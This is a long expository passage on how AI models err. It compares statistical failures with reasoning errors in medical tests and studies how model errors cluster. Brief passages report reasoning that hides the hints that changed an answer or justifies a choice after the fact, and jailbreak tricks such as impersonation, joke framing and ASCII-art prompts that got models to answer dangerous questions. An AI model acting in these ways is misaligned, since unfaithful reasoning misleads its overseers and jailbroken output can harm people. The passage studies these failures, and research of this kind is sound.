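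*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a larger test of 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Young cites earlier results of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87 per cent of the models' working text but only 29 per cent of their final answers, so a doctor who sees only the answer may miss a warning in the reasoning.

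Afolabi and colleagues also removed the models' written steps one at a time. Only about 10 per cent of the removals changed the answer, but the other steps may still have influenced it, because a model can often reconstruct a missing step from the rest. The 2026 review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal representations, so the evidence on that comes from more general tests.

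Boppana and colleagues made this comparison in DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. On exam questions that mainly required recall, their probes could often predict the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before it appeared in the text. On graduate-level science questions that required several linked steps, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved as the text grew, especially for R1. Stopping the reasoning once a probe predicted an answer with high confidence cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the recall questions but only 30 per cent on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

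A model can also settle on an action early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would use an external tool before it had written any reasoning. When they altered its internal activity to reverse the choice, the model often went on to justify the new choice in its text. But being able to read an answer early does not prove that the model has settled on it, as the title of *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) suggests. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models that eventually reached a right answer could give it after the first step less than 5 per cent of the time.

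These results are compatible if written steps help determine the answer on problems that need them but have little effect on problems a model can answer from memory. A wrong answer that was already determined before the steps began is better described as a statistical failure, with the steps added as justification. The text alone may not show whether this happened, so researchers also run experiments that change the problem to test whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns.

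### The two failures compared

The table compares the two kinds of failure and marks where they differ only in degree.

| | Statistical failure | Reasoning error | Kind of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The fitted function does not match the world for that kind of input. | A chain of steps contains a false premise or an invalid step, or omits something important. | A difference in kind, but a statistical failure can supply the false premise. |
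| Dependence on training frequency | Often strong. Rare inputs are risky, but shortcuts and subtle signs also cause failures on common ones. | Weaker. People and models can misuse familiar facts, though unfamiliar steps are less reliable. | Degree |
| What an inspector can find | The inputs on which the model fails and sometimes the features it used, but no faulty step in an argument. | The faulty step, if the record is complete and the steps produced the conclusion. | Degree |
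| Whether reflection can correct it | No, for a classifier with fixed weights, which gives the same output for the same image. | Often, if the check brings new evidence or a different point of view. | A difference in kind for simple classifiers, but of degree for reasoning models. |
| What repairs it | More relevant training data, better labels, a different model or narrower use. | A corrected premise, a restored step, a time-out or an independent reviewer. | Degree, since further training can also improve reasoning. |

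## When a language model gets a medical case wrong, which kind of error is it?

A language model that misdiagnoses a patient may have matched the case to a familiar pattern, reasoned badly about it, or both. The altered surgeon riddle, in which a reasoning model identified the boy's father as his mother, is a simple example. According to Stadelmann, the model's answer included the explanation that the riddle "plays on the assumption that a surgeon is male". This explains the usual riddle well, since the surgeon there is the boy's mother and the answer surprises people who picture surgeons as men, but it doesn't apply to the version the model received.

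Training had fitted the model to the usual riddle, so its error is a statistical failure. It is also a reasoning error, because the model's explanation rests on the false premise that the question leaves the surgeon's sex open.

Medical questions can produce the same behaviour. In 2025, Mount Sinai announced that its researchers had altered a well-known ethics case in which religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. In the new version, the parents had already consented, but many of the language models tested still recommended overriding a refusal that the parents had not made. The announcement gave no error rates, so it shows only that such errors happen.

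### Setting the familiar answer against the facts

In these tests, researchers take a question that models usually answer well and change a detail so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. A correct reply to the original question can't show whether the model matched a pattern or worked from the facts, because the two lead to different answers only on the altered question. A photograph of a school bus on a dirt road would test the hypothetical truck classifier in the same way.

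Psychologists studied this kind of fixation in people long before language models existed. They call it the Einstellung effect, after the German word for a mental set. Familiar features of a problem trigger a habitual method, which keeps the solver from finding a better one. The original surgeon riddle exploits such a habit in people, as the altered version does in language models.

A lower score on altered questions is evidence of pattern matching only if the new questions are no harder in other ways and the drop is too large to be chance. Studies vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

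### Removing the expected answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the correct option had been to reassure the patient. Once that was replaced, "None of the other answers" was correct because the remaining options were still wrong. A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed 68 of them. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68 questions and prompted them to reason step by step.

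| Model | Correct on original questions (of 68) | Correct on altered questions (of 68) | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the two reasoning models, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned from the clinical facts would have scored the same on both versions, because those facts had not changed.

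That goes too far, because the altered task is harder. A candidate originally had only to find the best option, but now must conclude that every other option is wrong, including any that might be a reasonable second choice. Models may also have learned from past exams that "none of the above" is rarely correct. That shortcut would be specific to exams and would do little harm on a hospital ward, where there is no list of options to choose from.

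To help separate these explanations, the researchers could replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers" and leave the correct one in place. If scores also fell on that test, the unfamiliar wording would be at least partly responsible. The study did not include this comparison, and no doctors took the altered test. The results still show that most of these models depended heavily on seeing the expected answer in the list.

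### Questions written to mislead

Doctors did take part in the other medical experiment from 2025. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 new multiple-choice questions that combine familiar cues with a fact that overrides them. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and about half include the option to seek more information.

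One question describes a lethargic patient who takes an anticoagulant and has no brain. Anticoagulants can cause bleeding in the brain, and medical texts often link the two, so GPT-4o's answer was a suspected bleed inside the skull. The correct answer was to ask for more of the patient's history. Another question concerned blood pressure and an amputated limb. The answer from OpenAI's o1 followed the usual practice of rechecking a doubtful reading, and supported it with the false claim that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead.

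The best models were DeepSeek R1 (52 per cent correct), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (50 per cent each), and o1 (48 per cent). Five doctors averaged 66 per cent, with two hours for the whole test, or 72 seconds per question. Kim and colleagues designed the questions to exploit suspected weaknesses in language models, so the gap does not measure how models and doctors would compare on ordinary patients. They accept that doctors are unlikely to meet such questions in practice.

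The doctors also fell into some of the traps, and on 20 of the 100 questions at least three of the five were wrong. R1 averaged 51 per cent on those 20, which implies about 52 per cent on the other 80, so the two sets were about equally hard for it. On nine of the 20, R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 attempts, and its explanations suggest that it had taken account of details that most of the doctors had not. A person and a language model can therefore make the same kind of error on different questions.

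### The same patient with a different history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a more controlled design, with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case that differ only in the evidence that should decide the diagnosis.

In one pair, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, breathlessness, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. A relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, the patient has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, in which a clot blocks an artery in the lung. The model in this example diagnosed a pneumothorax in both cases.

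Chen and colleagues measure a trap rate:

trap rate = pairs where the model gets the control right and repeats that diagnosis for the trap / all pairs where it gets the control right

GPT-5 diagnosed the control correctly in about 54 of every 100 pairs. In those 54 pairs, it repeated the old diagnosis for the trap case 28 times, switched to the correct one 16 times and gave some other wrong diagnosis 10 times. Its trap rate was therefore 52 per cent. The rate was 61 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 43 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

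Chen and colleagues infer that stronger models can be more vulnerable because they associate particular symptoms with particular diseases more strongly. The trap rate is poor evidence for this, since a model that changes its diagnosis at random will often avoid the trap without being right. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of only 37 per cent, but it diagnosed just 15 per cent of the controls correctly. A fairer measure is how often a model that got the control right also got the trap right. It was 29 per cent for both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21 per cent for Lingshu-7B and 20 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are all low, but they do not show that stronger models are more vulnerable.

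Some of the wrong answers may also be defensible. A past clot makes an embolism more likely, but it does not rule out a pneumothorax in a young smoker with a family history of the condition. The researchers chose cases in which the leading diagnoses were almost equally likely, which may help explain why even GPT-5 got only about half of the controls right. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and judged 96 per cent of them valid, but they did not take the test themselves, so there is no human trap rate for comparison.

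GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also vetted the pairs, and a pair entered the test only if at least two of the three agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. Yet these models usually failed to reach that diagnosis themselves. They could often recognise the right answer when shown it, which suggests that a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem.

Chen and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and divided the failures into three groups. In "blindness", the model never mentions the decisive evidence, such as the earlier clot. In "underthinking", it mentions the clot but does not work out what follows from it. In "overthinking", it explains the clot away, as the hypothetical doctor explained away a tumour as a scar. For GPT-5, the shares were about 35, 43 and 22 per cent. The paper describes the last two as shares of the cases in which the model mentioned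 the evidence, but the three figures add to 100, so they are probably shares of all the failures. GPT-5 itself sorted the failures, and human experts checked a subset.

All three groups look like reasoning errors, since each involves an omitted consideration or a bad inference. But we would also expect blindness from a statistical failure. If training had led the model to give a past clot little weight compared with a family history of pneumothorax, its text might never mention the clot. We can't tell from the written steps which description is better, because those steps may not have produced the answer.

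If a better procedure corrects an error without changing the underlying model, the old procedure was at least partly at fault. Chen and colleagues built a diagnostic procedure around an existing language model, Qwen3-32B. The procedure lists the patient's findings, searches for evidence that would separate the candidate diagnoses, and checks what each diagnosis predicts. It raised the share of pairs with both answers right from 12 to 20 per cent, and adding a memory of worked cases raised it to 24 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the medical databases the procedure consulted, though, and about three-quarters of the pairs still had at least one wrong answer.

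### Could a drop in score be luck?

A drop in a model's score can easily mislead, as a dispute about school mathematics shows. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a test that takes 100 math word problems from an existing collection and changes the names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. They found that 25 models consistently did worse on the variants, and argued that the models could not genuinely reason.

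In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-ran the test on 20 of the models. Fifty variants of one problem provide less evidence than 50 different problems, because if one variant is hard for a model, the others probably are too. Chance therefore affects the scores more than the total of 5,000 variants suggests. On 100 unrelated questions, a model with a true accuracy of 80 per cent would score below 76 or above 84 about a quarter of the time. After allowing for the links between variants, Długosz and colleagues found a statistically significant change in only 8 of the 20 models.

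The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which made the arithmetic harder. After adjusting for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the variants when it worked in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program to do the calculation. It had apparently set the problems up correctly and then miscalculated. In only two of the eight models, the researchers found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

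This weakens the original argument but doesn't prove that the models could reason. A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, especially with only 100 underlying problems. All 20 models were also old and fairly small.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the medical results. The four models without built-in reasoning lost between 26 and 38 percentage points in the "None of the other answers" test, which is far too much to be chance. R1's loss is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points. MedEinst has thousands of pairs, so its main uncertainty is whether the answer key is right in close cases. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing only irrelevant details, so that the right answer stays the same. Scores on a medical test called NOHARM fell even with changes of this kind.

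A wrong answer can also have a mundane cause. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models and used a language model to identify the first major error in each. Faulty logic was the most common of their 17 categories. Others included bad formatting, miscalculation, leaving out something the question required, and working out the right solution but choosing the wrong option.

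### High scores on ordinary exams

The same models do much better on unaltered questions. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026) gave four models 793 questions from Japan's medical licensing exam. GPT-5 got 96.3 per cent right, and the others scored between 95.6 and 97.2 per cent. About half the questions came from the 2025 exam, which the Japanese government released after the models' training data ended. No model did significantly worse on these than on questions from 2019, so the models were not simply recalling an answer key. They could still have benefited from patterns in earlier exams, because new questions resemble old ones.

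When a model reasons for longer, its errors may change in kind as well as become rarer. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) gave each of GPT-5.2's two modes the same 193 questions from a British exam for physicians three times. The fast mode gave 30 wrong answers out of 579, and the slower reasoning mode gave 16. Many of the fast mode's errors came from misreading the question or defaulting to a familiar diagnosis. The slower mode's errors were more varied, and a larger share involved a flawed chain of reasoning. These results are consistent with reasoning removing some pattern-matching errors and leaving other kinds, but 16 errors are too few to establish this.

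### Does generative AI reason?

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, draws a much broader conclusion in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*. She argues that language models can imitate human reasoning but "cannot reliably and predictably demonstrate consistent reasoning". She wants generative AI banned from weapon control until developers can predict when it will hallucinate.

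Cummings uses an example from the 1991 Gulf War to show what she thinks a weapon would have to reason about. Iraq put up a sign in English identifying a plant as a baby milk factory. The United States bombed the plant, saying it made biological weapons and the sign was a ruse. People still argue about whether it was a legitimate target. A decision-maker would have had to consider what the plant had previously made, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. Cummings thinks such decisions need expert judgement because no established rule fits and much of the relevant information is missing.

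Much of her evidence about reasoning concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023. She cites studies in which it produced successful plans in about 12 per cent of attempts, found correct routes in 10 to 15 per cent, and did worse than trainee doctors on difficult eye cases. She chose GPT-4 partly because it was the latest model with many published studies of its reasoning, and she does not count preprints as published. Excluding preprints filters out weak work, but it also means the evidence will lag behind the technology.

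The lag is now large. Cummings lists mathematics among the things that generative AI struggles to do on its own. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right when it could search the web and run programs, and 46 without the web. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. The answers were not publicly available, so the model could not have done this just by repeating familiar ones.

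However, the problems had known methods and definite answers. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, and they graded only the final result. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used detailed marking schemes and reported lower scores. Five models solved 49 to 68 per cent of the problems that asked them to derive published results. Without outside sources, they solved 19 to 74 per cent of the problems with modified theoretical conditions. The best score was higher on the modified problems, so changing the conditions did not lower every model's score.

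Cummings' general claim about reasoning is therefore out of date for well-defined calculations. Her argument about weapons is harder to dismiss, because the baby milk factory case did not come with its conditions stated, as a physics problem does. A model that calculates almost perfectly from a given premise can still choose the wrong premise when the facts are incomplete or resemble a more familiar case.

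### How one answer can be both kinds of error

The physics tests include errors of this sort. In one problem, about a four-dimensional space-time, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas from a published paper that had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, without adapting them. In another, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used the starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. It did not make that error when it had no access to the web. In these cases the models took a wrong premise from a source that closely resembled the problem, so calculating correctly from there could not give the right answer.

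Training can supply a wrong premise in the same way. The model's answer to the altered surgeon riddle follows if one assumes that the surgeon is not the boy's father. The boy is the surgeon's son, so the surgeon must then be his mother. The inference is valid, but the question contradicts the assumption. The assumption is a statistical failure, because it comes from a mismatch between what the model learned and this unusual question. The conclusion is a reasoning error, because it rests on a false premise.

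A simple calculation shows how much such errors can lower a score. If a wrong premise always leads to a wrong answer, then

*P*(right answer) = *P*(right premise) × *P*(sound steps | right premise).

A large drop in accuracy on altered cases does not show that a model can't reason. Suppose a model's steps are sound 95 per cent of the time, and it starts from the right premise in 98 per cent of familiar cases but only 60 per cent of altered ones. It will be right in 93 per cent of familiar cases and 57 per cent of altered ones. That drop of 36 points is as large as most of those in the "None of the other answers" test, even though the model's steps are equally reliable in both kinds of case.

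Researchers can look for the cause of a particular error by changing one thing at a time. They could replace the surgeon in the riddle with a plumber who "can't repair this boy's bicycle". If the model then identified the plumber as the boy's father, the familiar riddle had probably misled it. They could also keep the surgeon and ask the model to restate the facts before answering. If that corrected the answer, the model could reason from the right premise once it had written that premise down. Both changes might correct the same error, because the learned association and the failure to check it both contribute to it.

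The mixed case is also a problem for anyone reviewing a model's reasoning. A model that recommends overriding the parents in the transfusion case could correctly explain that the child will die without blood and that a court can authorise treatment against the parents' wishes. A doctor who checked only whether each step followed from the last might approve the recommendation. To find the error, the doctor would have to reread the case notes and see that the parents had already agreed.

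## Are AI errors harder to predict than human errors?

An institution can plan for errors if it knows roughly where to expect them. People have long experience of where other people go wrong, and much less of where language models do. Models' errors are not simply random. A model often fails repeatedly on one exact question, and other models tend to fail on it too. However, such questions are hard to identify in advance, partly because what people find difficult can be a poor guide to what models will get wrong.

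### The argument that AI errors are scattered

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI errors are notable more for their weirdness than for their number or severity. People tend to err at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say "I don't know" when asked another. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, which employers can anticipate and guard against. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and surgical teams count their instruments before they finish.

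Schneier and Sanders argue that a language model's errors are spread much more evenly across subjects than a person's. A model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and both answers would be worded with equal confidence. Even after a model has analysed profits correctly, a business can't rule out that it will make a mistake about what money is. Schneier and Sanders are mainly claiming that people can't foresee or make sense of AI errors, not that a model's answers vary from run to run.

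Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI and human errors are alike in several ways. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, just as they change people's answers to opinion polls. Models tend to produce names that were common in their training data, much as people favour whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve information from the beginning and end of a long document better than from the middle. Tricks that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else or passing off a request as a joke, can also get a model to break its rules. Other tricks that work on models would fool no human, and one group got a model to answer dangerous questions by drawing the words as pictures made of typed symbols.

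The essay gives examples but no measurements. Google DeepMind has since released a test that provides some. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. People typically needed about a minute per question. The researchers asked 18 current models each of the 544 questions six times.

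The errors were spread unevenly across subjects, and about 73 per cent of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Within a family of similar questions, however, the pattern was closer to the one Schneier and Sanders describe. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right in 95.6 per cent of single attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have got all 16 attempts at a family (four at each question) right about 49 per cent of the time. It did so 80.5 per cent of the time, so its errors did cluster.

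The failures clustered almost entirely on individual questions. The figure would still have been 77.4 per cent if failures on one question had been unrelated to failures on the other three. Among the 12 best models, most of the families that caused any failure did so on only one of their four questions. A developer who saw a model fail on one picture of mugs could expect it to fail on that picture again, but would learn little about whether it would fail on the next one.

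The test is limited as a comparison of people and machines. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong while they were writing the test, so the questions don't fairly represent ordinary tasks. They also gave people only one question from each family, so nobody knows whether human errors would have clustered more.

Some models now sometimes express doubt when they are wrong. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count hedging in correct answers, so these figures do not show whether hedging is a useful warning of error.

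### Splitting error into bias and variance

A model's answer can also change when someone asks the same question again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total "error-incoherence":

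error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A share of 0 means that the model's errors are the same every time.

Suppose a question has four options and A is right. We can write the right answer as the list (1, 0, 0, 0) and an answer of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, so any wrong answer has an error of 1 + 1 = 2. A model that always picks B has a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 0.

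A model that guesses evenly has an average answer of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so

bias² = 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

Each guess is equally far from that average, so the variance is also 0.75. The two parts add up to 1.5, which matches the average error of a model that is wrong three-quarters of the time, with an error of 2 each time.

The table adds three other invented models and the answer that a vote among a very large number of runs would produce.

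| Answers over many runs | Squared bias | Variance | Variance's share of error | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% | B (wrong) |
| A, B, C and D, 25% each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% | Any option, by luck |
| A 60%, B 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% | A (right) |
| A 40%, B 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% | B (wrong) |
| A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% | A (right) |

Voting removes errors only if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. The two models that choose only between A and B have the same variance, but taking the majority answer from 21 runs would raise the better model's accuracy from 60 to about 83 per cent and cut the worse model's from 40 to about 17 per cent.

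Voting doesn't improve the accuracy of the model that guesses evenly among four options, although half of its error is variance. Averaging its answers would remove the variance, but would give each option a 25 per cent chance. That result accurately reflects the model's uncertainty without answering the question.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, give the general condition:

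margin = *p* − *κ*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the model's accuracy on the question and *κ* is the share of its wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Extra independent votes push the result towards the right answer if the margin is positive, and towards the most popular wrong one if it is negative. If a model is right 40 per cent of the time and all its wrong answers are B, the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If its wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the margin is 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2.

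### Do longer reasoning and larger models make errors less consistent?

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples before the question, so some of the variance reflects changes in the input. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but squared error gave the same pattern.

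The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This is partly unsurprising because harder questions take longer. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, objects that sorting questions by reasoning length does not settle whether the paper's conclusion is right.

The researchers also divided the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half, so differences between questions can't be the whole explanation.

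It still does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, accuracy rose, and inconsistency fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Kelly and colleagues found something similar in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a 35 per cent chance of getting all 16 attempts at a family right at low effort, and a 68 per cent chance at maximum effort. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a sign that a run is going badly, while a larger reasoning allowance gives the model room to correct itself.

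Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or grew, but Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. In a separate experiment with o4-mini, they averaged up to 32 answers at a time. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change.

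The study's larger concern is whether future AI will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and its critics mostly address that. One of their objections also matters for medicine. Incoherence is a ratio, and *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that this ratio can be high for a model with almost no error, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that having such a model would be "a much better position to be in", and defended simple measurements as better predictors than thought experiments. That reply is reasonable, but a hospital would need to know the total error as well as the ratio, because a model that inconsistently harms one patient in a million is safer than one that harms one in a hundred, consistently or not.

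### Evidence that model errors cluster

Shen and Yao asked models each multiple-choice question 20 times and found that, when the majority was wrong, the wrong answers often concentrated on one option. On many questions, the wrong answers were all the same. This concentration was higher in larger models and in reasoning models.

The selection of questions exaggerates this concentration somewhat. A question counted only if one wrong option had won the vote, which is more likely when the errors are concentrated. The most common wrong answer also tends to get more than an even share by chance. If 20 wrong answers were spread at random over three options, the most popular option would get about 44 per cent of them on average, not 33. But chance would hardly ever put every wrong answer on the same option, so much of the concentration is probably real.

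If a model repeats its errors, running it again is a weak check on its answers. Shen and Yao took questions on which a Qwen3 model had changed its answer while reasoning, and compared a panel of three other models with a panel of three new runs of the Qwen3 model. On one set of questions, the mixed panel was right 55 per cent of the time and the repeat runs 25 per cent. On another set, the figures were 56 and 51 per cent. The mixed panel's advantage may come partly from greater ability, since one of its models has nearly nine times as many parameters as the Qwen3 model.

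*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the written mistakes of high-school students and language models. The researchers collected 224 student solutions to 14 mathematics problems and generated 224 more with language models. Human graders marked where each solution lost points. The researchers then used software that converts passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar content.

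The models' mistakes clustered more tightly than the students'. The average distance from a mistake to its nearest neighbours was 0.114 for models and 0.176 for students. The models' mistakes also separated more cleanly into groups, scoring 0.52 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.33 for the students'.

This comparison makes the machine answers more likely to cluster, because two runs of one model will often resemble each other. Sixteen student answers to a problem came from 16 papers, but the 16 machine answers came from seven mostly small models, each run two or three times with the same instruction to imitate a student. When Mao and colleagues removed the Qwen models, which had supplied many of the solutions, the models' nearest-neighbour distance rose from 65 to 85 per cent of the students', so the machine answers were still closer together than the students'.

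*GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) reports a similar contrast on a different task. When GPT-4o misread an emotion from a picture of someone's eyes, its wrong answers were concentrated on fewer options than people's. The study also compared a single model with a group of people, and different people can make different mistakes even if each person is consistent.

Mao and colleagues also found that students' mistakes were harder for language models to anticipate. A small model gave at least one word or symbol in the next step of a student's faulty reasoning an average probability of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for a machine's. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the same mark as the human graders to 68 per cent of the machine solutions but only 38 per cent of the students'. Two human graders agreed exactly on 82 per cent of a sample of the students' work. An error that surprises a doctor may therefore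 be predictable to another model, and one that surprises a model may be predictable to a doctor.

These results can all be true because the studies measure different things. Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that comes from answers changing between runs, including changes between right and wrong. Shen and Yao compare wrong answers only with one another. In the table, the model that answers A 40 per cent of the time and B 60 per cent has a variance share of 40 per cent, yet its wrong answers are identical. Mao and colleagues compare faulty steps from many solutions, which can resemble one another even if no model repeats its final answer. None of these studies measures whether errors spread across unrelated subjects, which is what Schneier and Sanders discuss.

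### Consistency does not reveal the cause

Statistical failures and lapses in reasoning can both produce errors that repeat or errors that vary, so whether an error repeats is not enough to tell which kind of failure caused it.

| | The same error every time | An error that varies |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical failure | The lung classifier returns "no malignancy" each time it receives the woman's scan. | A language model that never encountered a stranger's birthday in training gives a different date on each run. |
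| Reasoning error | A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for a smaller dose prescribes the usual dose to every such patient. | A model makes an arithmetic slip at a different step of a long dose calculation on each run, and sometimes makes none. |

Whether an error varies can depend on a software setting. Suppose a language model gives answer A a probability of 40 per cent and answer B 60 per cent. The answer changes between runs if the software picks by chance, but it is always B if the developer sets the software to pick the more probable option. The model's weights are identical in both cases, so the error has the same cause.

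Current models make both consistent and intermittent errors. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about half of the shortfall in reliability came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also criticizes Hägele and colleagues' measure, arguing that "incoherence" combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Repeating a question can show whether taking a majority vote might help, but finding the cause of the errors requires an experiment that changes the question or the model.

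Reading the model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people independently labelled the causes of 179 reasoning failures by language models and agreed on 83.5 per cent of them. Language models that labelled the same failures agreed with the people hardly more often than chance, and one did worse than chance.

### Do people and models fail on the same cases?

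If people and models failed on the same cases, a doctor could anticipate a model's errors by noticing which scans were difficult. Comparing their accuracy can't show whether they do, because two readers can each misread five scans in 100 without misreading any of the same ones. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two readers who are each 95 per cent accurate must agree (both right or both wrong) on at least 90 per cent of cases, even if their errors never coincide.

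Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This *κ* differs from the *κ* in Shen and Yao's formula. If two readers are each 95 per cent accurate and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent. If they share half of their errors, they agree on 95 per cent of cases, and *κ* is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. *κ* is 1 if they share all their errors and slightly below 0 if they share none.

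Geirhos and colleagues used images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The average *κ* between two people was 0.331. *κ* was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard neural network, but 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain. The two networks therefore shared far more errors with each other than with people, and more than people shared among themselves.

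That gap has narrowed in some tests. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models on a different set of altered images. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects. Thirty-four were more accurate than the human observers, but only four of them, led by Claude Opus 4.6, made errors that overlapped with people's as much as people's errors overlapped with each other's. The other 30 typically reached about 78 per cent of that level.

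The measure also counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. If a doctor calls a tumour a scar and a model calls it an infection, they count as agreeing, though the doctor's error is little help in predicting the model's answer. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) uses a stricter measure, based only on whether the two gave the same wrong answer in cases both got wrong.

How much language models' errors overlap with people's depends on the task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and 46 models with downloadable weights made mistakes on similar everyday questions about cause and effect, and that changing a single word could cause errors in both. Kelly and colleagues, however, found that across their 19 larger categories of question, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical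 deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Because the researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, the correlation might be weaker on ordinary tasks.

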